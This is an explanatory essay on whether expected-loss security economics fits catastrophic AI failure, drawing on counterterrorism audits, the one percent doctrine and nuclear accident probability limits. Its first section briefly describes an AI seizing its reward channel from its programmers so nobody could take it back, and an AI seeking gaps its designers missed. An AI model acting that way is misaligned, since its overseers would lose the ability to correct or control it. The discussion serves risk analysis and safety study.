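# Whether risk-based security economics applies to catastrophic and irreversible AI failures

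## What risk-based security economics says, and why AI catastrophe may be an exception

Risk-based security economics is the view that companies, governments and households should decide how much to spend on security by comparing the cost of each safeguard with the expected loss it prevents. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the loss, summed over all possible events. Security managers learn the method from textbooks, and *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) uses a version of it to judge whether measures against terrorism justify their cost. The method works best on losses that recur often enough to count. It is harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers fear a failure that would harm a whole society, or all of humanity, and that nobody could insure against or undo.

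### Expected loss in an ordinary case

In his 2008 essay *Security ROI*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes a shop with a 10% chance of being robbed each year and a loss of $10,000 per robbery. The expected loss is 0.10 × $10,000, or $1,000 a year, so a safeguard that ended robbery would be worth up to $1,000 a year to the owner. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth up to $500, so the owner would come out $200 ahead by buying it for $300 and $200 behind by buying it for $700.

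Security managers call the expected yearly loss the annual loss expectancy. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* defines it as the value of the asset, times the share of it that one incident would destroy, times the number of incidents expected in a year. The owner should not buy a control that costs more than the amount by which it reduces this expected loss. In symbols, a control that lowers the probability of a loss *H* by Δ*p* pays for itself only if it costs less than Δ*p* × *H*.

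This reasoning became the usual answer to security absolutism, the demand for defences that no attacker could beat. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (2004) argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* that perfect defences cost too much. He observed that banks know how to make a safe deposit box very hard to rob, but because the box is expensive and inconvenient, people use it only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. Software could not be made perfectly secure even with unlimited money, since secure systems are complicated and complicated systems contain mistakes. Security also interferes with the work people bought the computer to do.

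That last cost is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it. Cormac Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) put a figure on it for phishing, the use of fake websites to steal passwords. Herley divided annual American phishing losses of $60 million among 180 million adults online, which gave 33 cents each, or about 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage of the time. Any advice on spotting fake web addresses that took a user longer than that each year would therefore cost more than all the fraud it could prevent. The estimate covers only direct losses, and Herley admitted that for many attacks nobody knew how often they succeeded. But the poor data don't undermine his point that people have limited effort to give to security, and that once they have used it up, they can follow a new piece of advice only by dropping an old one.

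### Worst-case thinking in the same shop

Worst-case thinking means choosing as if the worst possible outcome were certain, or as if its probability did not matter. A shopkeeper who thought this way would assume a robbery next year and pay up to $10,000 to stop it, ten times the expected loss. In Herley's general rule, the worst case exceeds the average harm by a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of people who fall victim in a year. For phishing he put *p* at 0.0037, which makes the factor about 270. The shopkeeper could also imagine a worse outcome, such as an armed raid in which a clerk dies. No camera or lock can rule that out, so a shopkeeper who ignored its probability would have to close the shop.

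Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, objected that worst-case thinking considers risks but ignores benefits, requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible, and rewards imagination over knowledge. His most damaging objection is that it can support either side of any dispute. For example, a nuclear power station might melt down, but a country that refuses to build one might run short of power and fall into disorder. Officials have reasoned this way about real threats. Dick Cheney, then US vice president, apparently did so in 2001, when he proposed treating a 1% chance of nuclear help for Al Qaeda as a certainty, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012).

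Schneier, the best-known critic of worst-case thinking, was nearly as critical of expected-loss calculations for rare events that cause enormous damage. In *Security ROI* he asked what a chlorine plant should spend each year to reduce the risk of a terrorist attack. A deadly explosion might cost $100 million or $10 billion, and the yearly odds might be one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Depending on the guesses used, the answer ranges from $10 to $100,000. In an interview with ZDNet's *Security expert* he compared the exercise to "multiplying zero by infinity". He did not believe that the standard calculation gives usable answers for extreme events, and an AI catastrophe, if it is possible at all, would be one.

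### What counts as a catastrophic AI failure

A catastrophic AI failure is harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, caused by AI misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Legal scholars often define catastrophe by the number of deaths. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which proposes how US federal agencies should treat extreme risks, reserves "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. It separates these from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the loss of humanity's future, but holds that the two raise largely the same policy questions.

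*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, drawing on more than 100 experts. According to a summary by the policy institute IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the review places biological and chemical dangers under malicious use, and possible loss of control under malfunctions. Systemic risk, another category, covers harms such as damage to labour markets and human autonomy.

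Misuse requires someone who intends harm. For example, a small group might use an AI model to design a pathogen more contagious than any natural one, work out how to produce it, and release it in several cities.

Lampson noted that vandals get more impressive results when most computers share the same weakness, but a shared weakness can do as much damage without anyone intending harm. Suppose that grid operators in a dozen countries let the same AI model balance their electricity supply, and that the model has a flaw that testing missed. An unusual heatwave could trigger the flaw everywhere within an hour and leave the power off for weeks.

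Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal of its own and people can no longer stop or correct it. The standard illustration is AIXI, a mathematical model of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI picks whatever actions bring it the highest reward signal, and Hutter assumed that programmers would control that signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would do better to seize the reward channel from the programmers and make sure nobody could ever take it back. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from a website on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend), stresses that this behaviour would follow from AIXI's specification, not from a malfunction. AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. The example shows where a badly chosen goal can lead, but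 not how likely a real system is to go the same way. In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed assessing loss-of-control risk among the field's research priorities.

### Four features that might break the method

The shopkeeper's calculation depends on conditions so ordinary that nobody states them. An AI catastrophe might violate four of them.

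The losses from an AI catastrophe may have no clear upper bound. A robber can take only what the shop holds, but nobody agrees on the cost of human extinction. Phillips-Robins cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who put it at a minimum of $600 trillion, and adds that many estimates are far higher. At Posner's figure, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million a year. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would be $600 billion a year. Phillips-Robins accepts that extinction puts some limit on the loss, but the expected loss then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit.

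An AI catastrophe may be uninsurable. Theft insurance replaces a large, uncertain loss with a small, certain one, and the shopkeeper can learn from the premium how an outsider with money at stake judges the risk. Insurers can offer it because only a few shops are robbed in any year and past claims give them data on the risk. Schneier regarded such data as the key to calculating expected loss, and in 2008 he found too little of it even for ordinary computer crime. A disaster that struck every policyholder at once would leave no unharmed customers whose premiums could pay the claims. There would still be an expected loss, but whoever bore it would have no market price to check their estimate against and no way to transfer the risk.

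Lampson held that everyday security depends more on police than on locks: victims recover, courts punish, and buyers who have suffered serious damage demand better products. An AI catastrophe may allow no second try. An irreversible loss, one that no later action or payment can undo, rules out recovery. In a one-shot decision, failure also removes the chance to learn and try again. Not every irreversible loss does this, since engineers can still redesign a junction after a road death. Lampson granted that mistakes matter more in national security, where the stakes are higher and no court can punish the attacker, but he thought this special case had misled his field into expecting perfection from ordinary computers.

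Risk estimates also depend on how the opponent behaves. The shop's 10% comes from past robberies, and it holds only while robbers keep behaving as they did. An adaptive adversary observes the defences and responds to them, so the probability of loss changes when the defences change. Human criminals already do this. Herley describes how phishers switched from numeric addresses to misspelt bank names, and later to addresses containing the real bank's name, while the advice to users lagged behind. An AI system that optimizes for a goal at odds with its designers' wishes could search for gaps that no designer had thought of. An estimate of the chance of failure would then be based on a list of attacks that omits the most important ones.

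Each of these features can be present without the others. A large asteroid could end humanity, but it does not adapt to our defences. A space probe gets one chance to work, but its owners know what it cost. Phishers adapt constantly, but they steal sums that banks can refund. Home insurers commonly refuse to cover war damage, even though the loss cannot exceed the value of the house. The features also do not all apply to every kind of AI failure. The grid accident involves no adversary. The threat of prison may deter the people behind a misuse attack, but it would not deter an AI system. Anyone who argues that AI catastrophe is an exception therefore has to say which feature makes it one.

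### Two rival conclusions

One conclusion is that stakes of this kind justify a return to worst-case thinking. On this view, when a loss has no agreed limit and its probability has no credible source, multiplying the two gives a meaningless number, and a society that acts on it cannot correct the error afterwards. It should instead follow the rule decision theorists call maxmin and pick the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins rejects this rule but reports arguments from the other side. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King hold that describing nuclear annihilation or human subjection to robots in terms of probabilities misleads the public. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that where probabilities lack any credible basis, maxmin is as rational as choosing by the best possible outcome, which permits worst-case thinking but does not require it.

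Engineers have a more practical version of worst-case thinking, which is part of what AI alignment researchers call the security mindset. The Arbital article contends that if NASA found that a probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, it would fix the fault without asking how often that happens, because software that can crash at all has a design flaw. This is milder than strict worst-case thinking. The engineer assumes only that estimating the likelihood of a crash is a poor use of time when the system has to work on the first attempt, not that the crash will happen.

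The opposing view is that high stakes change the numbers in the calculation but not the method. Phillips-Robins argues that nobody can avoid probabilities, because a policymaker who does nothing about a danger is already betting that action would do more harm than good. He tests maxmin on a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term harm to millions. Under maxmin, the regulator would have to reject the drug, which he thinks cannot be right. The rule also doesn't help when both acting and not acting could lead to disaster, as may be the case with AI systems that could cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. Some defenders of precaution would apply it only to plausible disasters, but they then need a number to define what counts as plausible, and once they have that number they could do the full calculation.

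This approach can still justify enormous precautions when a very large loss has a modest probability. Phillips-Robins also concedes a good deal to the doubters. He wants agencies to treat the figures as rough indicators and to support them with an argument in words whenever a tiny probability of a vast loss drives the result. A commenter on the Arbital article, writing from inside the AI field, argues that anyone who recommends stricter engineering is implicitly claiming that the extra work costs less than the failures it prevents. The commenter accepts, however, that the costs and benefits for AI look quite different from those of ordinary security.

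The two camps might recommend the same budget. But if new evidence suggested that catastrophe was ten times less likely than people had thought, those who trust the risk calculation would cut spending, perhaps steeply, while those who reason from the worst case would leave it unchanged.

Several kinds of evidence bear on who is right. Audits of counterterrorism spending, including Mueller and Stewart's, show how the calculation performs against rare attacks by human adversaries. It has four inputs: the consequences of an attack, its likelihood, how much a security measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. The engineering record of nuclear weapons concerns a catastrophic accident that designers had to prevent without ever having seen one. Economists have built formal models of irreversible choices and of fat-tailed losses, where the probability of larger losses falls so slowly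 that extreme ones can dominate the average. Tests and incident records bear on whether AI systems act as adversaries at all. Insurers' coverage and prices show which losses they believe they can measure. Expert forecasts bear on whether anyone can put a defensible probability on AI catastrophe. Companies and regulators also adopt risk thresholds, the stated levels of probability or harm above which they judge an activity unacceptable, and these show whether institutions can act on such a probability.

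## Audits of counterterrorism spending and the one percent doctrine

After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, worst-case thinking entered American government policy. Some officials believed that nuclear terrorism would be so destructive that they had to act on even a small chance of it. Ten years later the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart compared the cost of the country's extra security with the damage it could have prevented, and concluded that the government had misspent a great deal of money.

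### How the doctrine arose

In November 2001, intelligence advisers told Dick Cheney about a meeting in Kandahar, Afghanistan, a month before the September 11 attacks. Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior official of Pakistan's atomic energy commission. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that UTN, a group Mahmood helped found, had offered to help Libya build nuclear weapons. The advisers began to debate how likely it was that Al Qaeda had received a similar offer.

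Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping Al Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in his book *The One Per Cent Doctrine* (2006), and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examined it in the London Review of Books in 2008. Waldron could see why officials might find the doctrine liberating. Intelligence analysts normally try to establish whether a threat is real, or how probable it is, before anyone acts. Under Cheney's rule, officials can act on a small chance of catastrophe without working out how small it is.

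The case for acting early had some merit. During the Cold War the United States had relied on deterrence, threatening enemies with unacceptable retaliation. Stern and Wiener (2006) explain in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that deterrence fails against suicide attackers, who do not fear death and may have no territory to retaliate against. The first proof that such attackers had a nuclear weapon might be its explosion. In September 2002 the Bush administration adopted a national security strategy that allowed attacks on potential enemies before a threat was imminent.

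Stern and Wiener recognized this as the Precautionary Principle, which is familiar from environmental treaties and holds that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger versions shift the burden of proof, so that a manufacturer must show that a chemical is safe, just as Saddam Hussein had to show in 2003 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Stern and Wiener noticed that the political right tended to favour precaution against terrorism and oppose it against pollution, while the left did the reverse. They thought both sides should consider the consequences of precaution, because a policy that makes a surprise attack less likely also makes a needless war more likely.

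### Counting 1% as 100%

A shopkeeper who treats a 10% chance of robbery as a certainty would overspend tenfold. Cheney's one percent doctrine treats a 1% chance of attack as a certainty, which raises the factor to a hundred. If a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 billion, but an official who treats the attack as certain would pay up to $1 trillion to prevent it.

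Cheney's 1% was the chance that scientists were helping Al Qaeda, not the chance of an explosion. If a group with that help had a 10% chance of building and using a bomb, the expected loss would be $1 billion. Treating the help as certain would justify spending $100 billion. An official who also ignored the difficulty of the remaining steps would spend up to $1 trillion, a thousand times the expected loss.

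The doctrine works even less well when there are many threats. Ten unrelated threats with a 1% chance each would produce an average of 0.1 attacks, but the doctrine requires a full response to all ten. It also gives officials no reason to deal with a 50% threat before a 1% threat. Waldron gives the example of a suspicion that Al Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of its targets in the pixels of digital photographs. It led to large numbers of soldiers being sent to Grand Central Station in New York at various times in 2003, though Waldron thought the suspicion had almost no basis.

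The doctrine also leaves out the harm done by the response. Waldron's example was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People who sincerely believed that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at perhaps one in three or one in five, far above Cheney's threshold. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, and the occupation left the United States unable to use force in support of the doctrine anywhere else. Waldron made a similar argument about torture. Many opponents of torture would allow it in the imaginary case of a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is hidden. If a 1% chance counts as certainty, they would have to allow the torture of a hundred prisoners even though, on average, only one of them would know anything.

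Applied consistently, the one percent doctrine would also have ruled out invading Iraq, because there was surely more than a 1% chance that the war would destabilize the region, and officials would have had to treat that as certain. Mueller and Stewart (2011) make this objection in *Terror, Security, and Money*, and quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that the Precautionary Principle "forbids all courses of action". They also draw on Schneier's essay on worst-case thinking, which he called "possibilistic thinking" because people who do it consider only whether a disaster could happen.

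### Probability neglect

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) described the underlying error before Cheney's remark became public. Sunstein argued that when people feel strong emotions about a bad outcome, they focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. His clearest evidence came from an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and the median answer rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. When they asked others about a short, painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10.

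Sunstein then ran his own experiment on 83 law students at the University of Chicago, who said what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others a gruesome one, and the risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer from $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, the offer rose proportionally less, from $133 to $241, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a repeat at Harvard, where the contrast was sharper. The average offer rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. Each of the four Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 people, so these averages could easily be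 off by a lot.

A failed replication has also weakened the general theory behind the shock experiment. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated psychology studies, lists one attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, by Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) in *Many Labs 2*. It found a very small effect in the opposite direction from the prediction. That attempt concerned attractive outcomes, not shocks, so it did not test the result that Sunstein relied on.

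He has better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, with or without strong emotion. Kunreuther and colleagues, for example, found that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. That may explain why voters put up with a doctrine like Cheney's, but it does not refute the doctrine, because Cheney knew that 1% was small and proposed to ignore that.

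Sunstein also made an exception for cases where people cannot assign probabilities at all, writing that they might then do well to focus on the worst case. Cheney's defenders could use this exception, because nobody had calculated his 1% from past cases of scientists meeting terrorists, and Cheney may have meant only that his advisers could not rule the danger out. Sunstein thought governments could usually find probabilities much better than individuals can, but only where the information exists.

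### Why 1% is not zero

Probability neglect can also make people too relaxed. In a study Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% of them said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to 1%. One person may reasonably ignore a one in 500,000 risk of death, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people who all face that risk should expect 400 deaths.

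In *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, the economist Gernot Wagner replied that Cheney was wrong to equate 1% with certainty, but would have been just as wrong to call it "basically zero". Wagner had written the book *Climate Shock* with Martin Weitzman, who studied fat-tailed losses and whether extreme outcomes can overwhelm a cost-benefit calculation. They estimated about a 10% chance that the planet would eventually warm by 6°C without a major change of course. Wagner proposed a price on carbon, which he compared to an insurance premium.

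Wagner applied the same reasoning to asteroids. One wide enough to end civilization, about 10 kilometres across, arrives every 50 to 100 million years, and engineers could test a way of deflecting it for $2–3 billion over ten years. Wagner thought the case for spending the money was beyond argument. But if the loss were $600 trillion, Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, the expected loss would be only $6–12 million a year, and the test would need roughly 170 to 500 years to pay for itself. The case is much stronger if deflection also works on smaller, more common asteroids, or if the end of civilization would cost far more than Posner's minimum. Without an assumption like these, Wagner was doing what he criticized in Cheney, deciding the question by the size of the disaster.

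### Mueller and Stewart's audit

Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that US spending on domestic security in the decade after the September 11 attacks exceeded its 2001 level by a total of $690 billion in 2010 dollars. Federal homeland security programmes accounted for $360 billion of this, and intelligence, state and local governments, and private companies for $110 billion each. Mueller and Stewart added $417 billion of indirect costs, including $100 billion for the time passengers lost in airport queues and $245 billion for lost output and consumer welfare. Excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the total was $1.1 trillion.

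They then judged this spending with a version of the shopkeeper's formula:

Benefit = probability of a successful attack × loss from the attack × reduction in risk

The probability in the formula is the probability of an attack without the security measures, and it can exceed one if it stands for several attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart did not know how many attacks the new spending had prevented, so they solved the formula for how many attacks there would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost. The advantage of this method, called break-even analysis, is that it doesn't require knowing the probability beforehand.

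They used a cost of $75 billion a year, which is the increase in annual government spending between 2001 and 2009: $50 billion for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local programmes. (This is different from total federal homeland security spending in 2009, which was also about $75 billion.) Using this figure favoured the government, because they estimated the full cost for 2009, with private spending and indirect costs, at $132 billion.

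They assumed the reduction in risk rather than measuring it. They supposed that older security measures and a more watchful public had removed half the risk and that the new spending had removed another 45 percentage points, leaving 5%. They considered this generous to the new spending. Passengers and crew, not the new airport screening, had stopped the attempts to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor had reported the smoking car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

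A small attack of that kind might cost $100 million, which they regarded as a high estimate. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million × 0.45 gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. Larger attacks need to be less frequent:

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square plot, 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
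| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | 11 September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear device in a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear device at Grand Central Station | 1 every 30 years |

If the spending had prevented one attack like the London bombings every year, each dollar would have bought three cents of benefit.

In their book, Mueller and Stewart found that hardened cockpit doors may well be worth their cost, but that armed air marshals on flights are not. Some security measures might have increased deaths, because airport delays persuade some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. One study estimated the extra road deaths at 500 or more a year. By comparison, in the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones.

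An audit of counterterrorism spending has to assign a dollar value to deaths. Mueller and Stewart valued 500 road deaths at $3.2 billion, or $6.4 million each. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life, and they derive it from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Waldron objected that poor people pay less for safety only because they have less money, so the method assigns their lives a lower value. His objection matters for deciding whom to protect, but it would not justify the spending Mueller and Stewart examined. That spending would have to prevent 1,667 Times Square bombings a year to break even, and preventing one a year would be enough only if the damage from it were valued at $167 billion.

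### How the department estimated risk

The Department of Homeland Security had promised to do this kind of analysis itself. Michael Chertoff, who took charge of it in 2005, said that risk should drive its priorities. But Mueller and Stewart searched the department's publications and found only one numerical estimate of how much any measure reduced risk. They found no numbers for the likelihood of an attack, only adjectives such as "imminent" and "persistent".

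When the department did use numbers, it sometimes combined them wrongly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it often scored a potential target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that scored 80 and 0 would rank above one that scored 50 and 20, despite having no chance of being attacked. Multiplying the scores, as any calculation of expected loss requires, would give the first target zero.

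In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a review of risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security. Congress had requested the review. The council's committee spent nearly two years studying the department's methods, and Mueller and Stewart reproduce its findings. Outside natural disasters, the committee found no risk analysis good enough to support the department's decisions, and it advised placing "only low confidence" in most of what the department produced. It knew of no study that had checked the department's risk models against reality. It also called it unacceptable that the department tended to give more weight to consequences, which were easier to estimate, than to threats, which were more uncertain.

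The committee thought better of the department's natural disaster models, which it called "near state of the art". They used extensive data and had passed tests against real events. The department could therefore estimate expected losses well for floods and storms but badly for terrorism. Poor management explains part of the difference, since the committee found very little expertise in risk analysis among the staff. But storms also occur often enough for analysts to check their forecasts and, unlike terrorists, do not adapt to defenses.

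The review only partly supports Mueller and Stewart's demand for "numbers, not adjectives", though they took it as backing. The committee also criticized the department for putting too much effort into quantification and for trusting highly uncertain numbers. Without better data, a department that followed Mueller and Stewart's advice could easily have made these mistakes more often.

### Testing the audit

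Mueller and Stewart write that the new measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, but on their own assumptions the measures would have to stop only 750, since 750 × $100 million is $75 billion. The 1,667 figure is the number of attacks that would succeed with no protection at all. Older measures and public vigilance would stop about 833 of them, the new spending would stop 750, and 83 would get through. Without the new spending, the 750 would also succeed, so the country would suffer about 833 attacks a year. That is half the published figure, but still more than two a day.

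The conclusion for small attacks does not depend on the assumed 45% either. Even if the new spending had stopped every attack, it would have had to stop 750 small attacks a year to break even. With the full yearly cost of $132 billion and the original 45%, the break-even number would be 2,933 attacks a year.

Defenders of the spending could reply that terrorism was rare because security had deterred it. Mueller and Stewart accepted that this was possible, but they put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million a year. Regulators often begin to regard a risk as unacceptable at one in 100,000. To reach that level, terrorism would have to become 35 times deadlier and kill more than 3,000 people a year. The defenders would need to believe that security was preventing an attack like that of 11 September every year. Mueller and Stewart did not find this believable,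 because most of the plots police had uncovered were amateurish and would have killed far fewer people even if all had succeeded.

Terrorists may also move to another target when one becomes too well protected. Stern and Wiener wanted analysts to anticipate this. Mueller and Stewart agreed that it happens and used it as an argument against guarding individual buildings, since protecting one may only send the attacker to another. A single figure for risk reduction cannot represent this behavior. Its omission from this audit probably favors the government, because displaced attacks would mean that the new spending reduces risk by less than 45%.

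Indirect losses are harder to estimate. The audit's $200 billion estimate for 11 September includes economic damage far beyond the $35 billion that insurers covered, and Mueller and Stewart doubted that a second attack would cause the same economic shock. They also considered an attack that provokes a war as expensive as the one in Iraq. With the war counted as part of the loss, the security spending would be worthwhile if it prevented such an attack about once every 30 years. However, a government can avoid that cost by not starting the war, and Mueller and Stewart regarded restraint as the cheapest counterterrorism measure.

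Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police at night, whose horses' hooves reassure residents even if patrol cars are better at catching criminals. Fear is itself a loss, so if screening makes millions of passengers less afraid, the audit may undervalue it. Mueller and Stewart reply, in effect, that officials created much of the fear themselves by repeatedly warning of attacks that never came. Both claims could be true, in which case part of the spending went to relieving fear that official warnings had caused.

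The audit cites insurance premiums as evidence that the probability of an attack can be estimated. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly risk below one in 30,000. But most insurers had excluded terrorism after 2001, and they returned to the market after a federal law committed the government to paying part of very large claims. Because the premiums leave out the government's share of the risk, they can't be used to measure the whole risk.

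### One very large attack

The audit is most vulnerable on the last case in its table, nuclear terrorism. Mueller and Stewart imagined a 10-kiloton device exploding at Grand Central Station on a busy day, with losses of up to $5 trillion. The extra spending would be worthwhile if at least one such attack were expected every 30 years, a yearly probability of 3.3%. At a probability of 1%, the spending would produce a net loss of $53 billion a year, and at 5% a net gain of $38 billion. Treating the 1% chance as a certainty, as Cheney did, would turn the $53 billion loss into an apparent gain of more than $2 trillion. But someone who believed the probability was 5% could justify the spending with the ordinary calculation, without Cheney's doctrine.

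Mueller and Stewart reasonably argued that if nuclear terrorism is the worry, the government should spend on preventing it, not use it to justify other security spending. Chertoff had used it that way in 2008. Faced with the charge that terrorists kill very few people, he defended his department by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, which accounted for only a limited part of its budget. If the whole $75 billion reduced the nuclear risk by only 5%, it would break even only if such an attack would otherwise happen every three or four years. A $2 billion programme aimed at nuclear materials that achieved the same 5% reduction would break even at one attack every 125 years.

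That answer can guide where the government spends, but it does not limit the total. In Mueller and Stewart's formula, the break-even probability is inversely proportional to the loss. At Posner's $600 trillion for human extinction, spending $75 billion a year to cut the risk by 45% would break even if extinction were expected once every 3,600 years. If the loss were a thousand times larger, the same spending would break even at once every 3.6 million years. Mueller and Stewart could reach a firm verdict in their audit because no terrorist attack had destroyed more than about $200 billion, and because they set $5 trillion as the extreme upper limit on what terrorists might destroy.

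They also assumed that society recovers. The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of an earlier book by Mueller, reports his view that a country that does not overreact can readily absorb even an attack that kills thousands. Assuming recovery is reasonable for terrorism with conventional weapons, but it would be false for any disaster that left nobody able to recover. Assigning a larger dollar figure to the loss does not fully capture that difference.

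The audit's conclusion about small attacks can be tested against the historical record. If attacks on the scale of the Times Square plot had been frequent enough to justify the spending, about 83 a year would still have succeeded despite all the security measures. Americans would have noticed that many attacks, and nothing like that happened, so the audit gives strong evidence that the new spending cost far more than it saved on attacks of this size.

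The record of attacks is almost useless for judging spending against nuclear terrorism. Suppose that without any protection, terrorists would set off a $5 trillion bomb every 30 years, the rate at which the spending breaks even. If the spending removed 95% of that risk, one attack would succeed every 600 years, and the chance of a decade without an attack would be 98%. Without protection, it would still be 71%. A decade without an attack is therefore likely whether the money was well spent or wasted, and nobody could tell which from the accounts.

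Mueller and Stewart tried to close this gap by arguing that people who expect far more destructive terrorism must explain why terrorists would suddenly become so much more capable. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur had predicted that some terrorist groups would almost certainly use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and 15 years later Mueller and Stewart pointed out that he had been wrong. Their demand is fair where the past is a good guide. But the RAND analyst Gregory Treverton, who told worried Americans that their chance of dying in a terrorist attack was essentially zero, added that this held "barring a major discontinuity". Regulation's *A False Sense of Insecurity* (2004), which also considered the terrorist threat exaggerated, accepted that this could change if terrorists acquired the means to kill masses of people and used them routinely. The Cato Institute's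 *Terrible Ifs* favours cost-benefit analysis over the Precautionary Principle, but concedes that cost-benefit analysis "relies on unavailable information" about how large and how likely the harm is.

Wagner's most extreme example shows how much can depend on that missing information. Some people feared that particle colliders might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Scientists' upper limits on the yearly chance ranged from 0.002% down to 0.0000000002%. For a loss of $600 trillion, those limits give expected losses of $12 billion and $1,200 a year. An audit of past spending on collider safety could not narrow the range, because either probability is consistent with the absence of a disaster so far. Audits of AI security can test spending on frequent losses such as fraud, as Mueller and Stewart tested spending on small bombings,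 but the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened has to come from another kind of evidence.

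## Probability limits for accidental nuclear detonation

No accident has ever caused a nuclear detonation, so nobody can estimate the probability from past cases. American officials set numerical limits on it anyway, first in studies during the 1950s and then in a 1968 standard for weapon designers. In their audit, Mueller and Stewart asked whether safeguards were worth their cost. A probability limit, which is one kind of risk threshold, instead sets the required level of safety before anyone has calculated the cost of reaching it.

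### Limits borrowed from natural disasters

In 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments considered how many accidental nuclear explosions the country could tolerate. Its analysts matched each major American catastrophe of the previous fifty years to the size of nuclear explosion that would have done similar damage. They reasoned that a nation that had survived earthquakes, floods and tornadoes at a given rate could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a secret report by the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, gives their figures. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the report and cited it in his book *Command and Control* (2013).

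The 1957 report barely explains how the Army reached its numbers. In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to reconstruct them. The table below compares his results with the Army's limits. Yields are in kilotons and megatons (thousands and millions of tons of TNT).

| Yield of the weapon | Army's limit on detonations per year in peacetime | Hellman's reconstruction | Chance of at least one in ten years at the Army's limit |
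|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 (starting point) | 0.01% |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.05% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 4,700 | 0.3% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 1 in 220 | 8% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 1 in 47 | 39% |

Hellman assumed that deaths rise with the area a blast destroys. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius, so a weapon ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area. Its probability limit must therefore be 4.6 times as strict to keep expected deaths the same. This rule fits the Army's figures fairly well, although the Army allowed about twice as many accidents with small weapons as the rule would.

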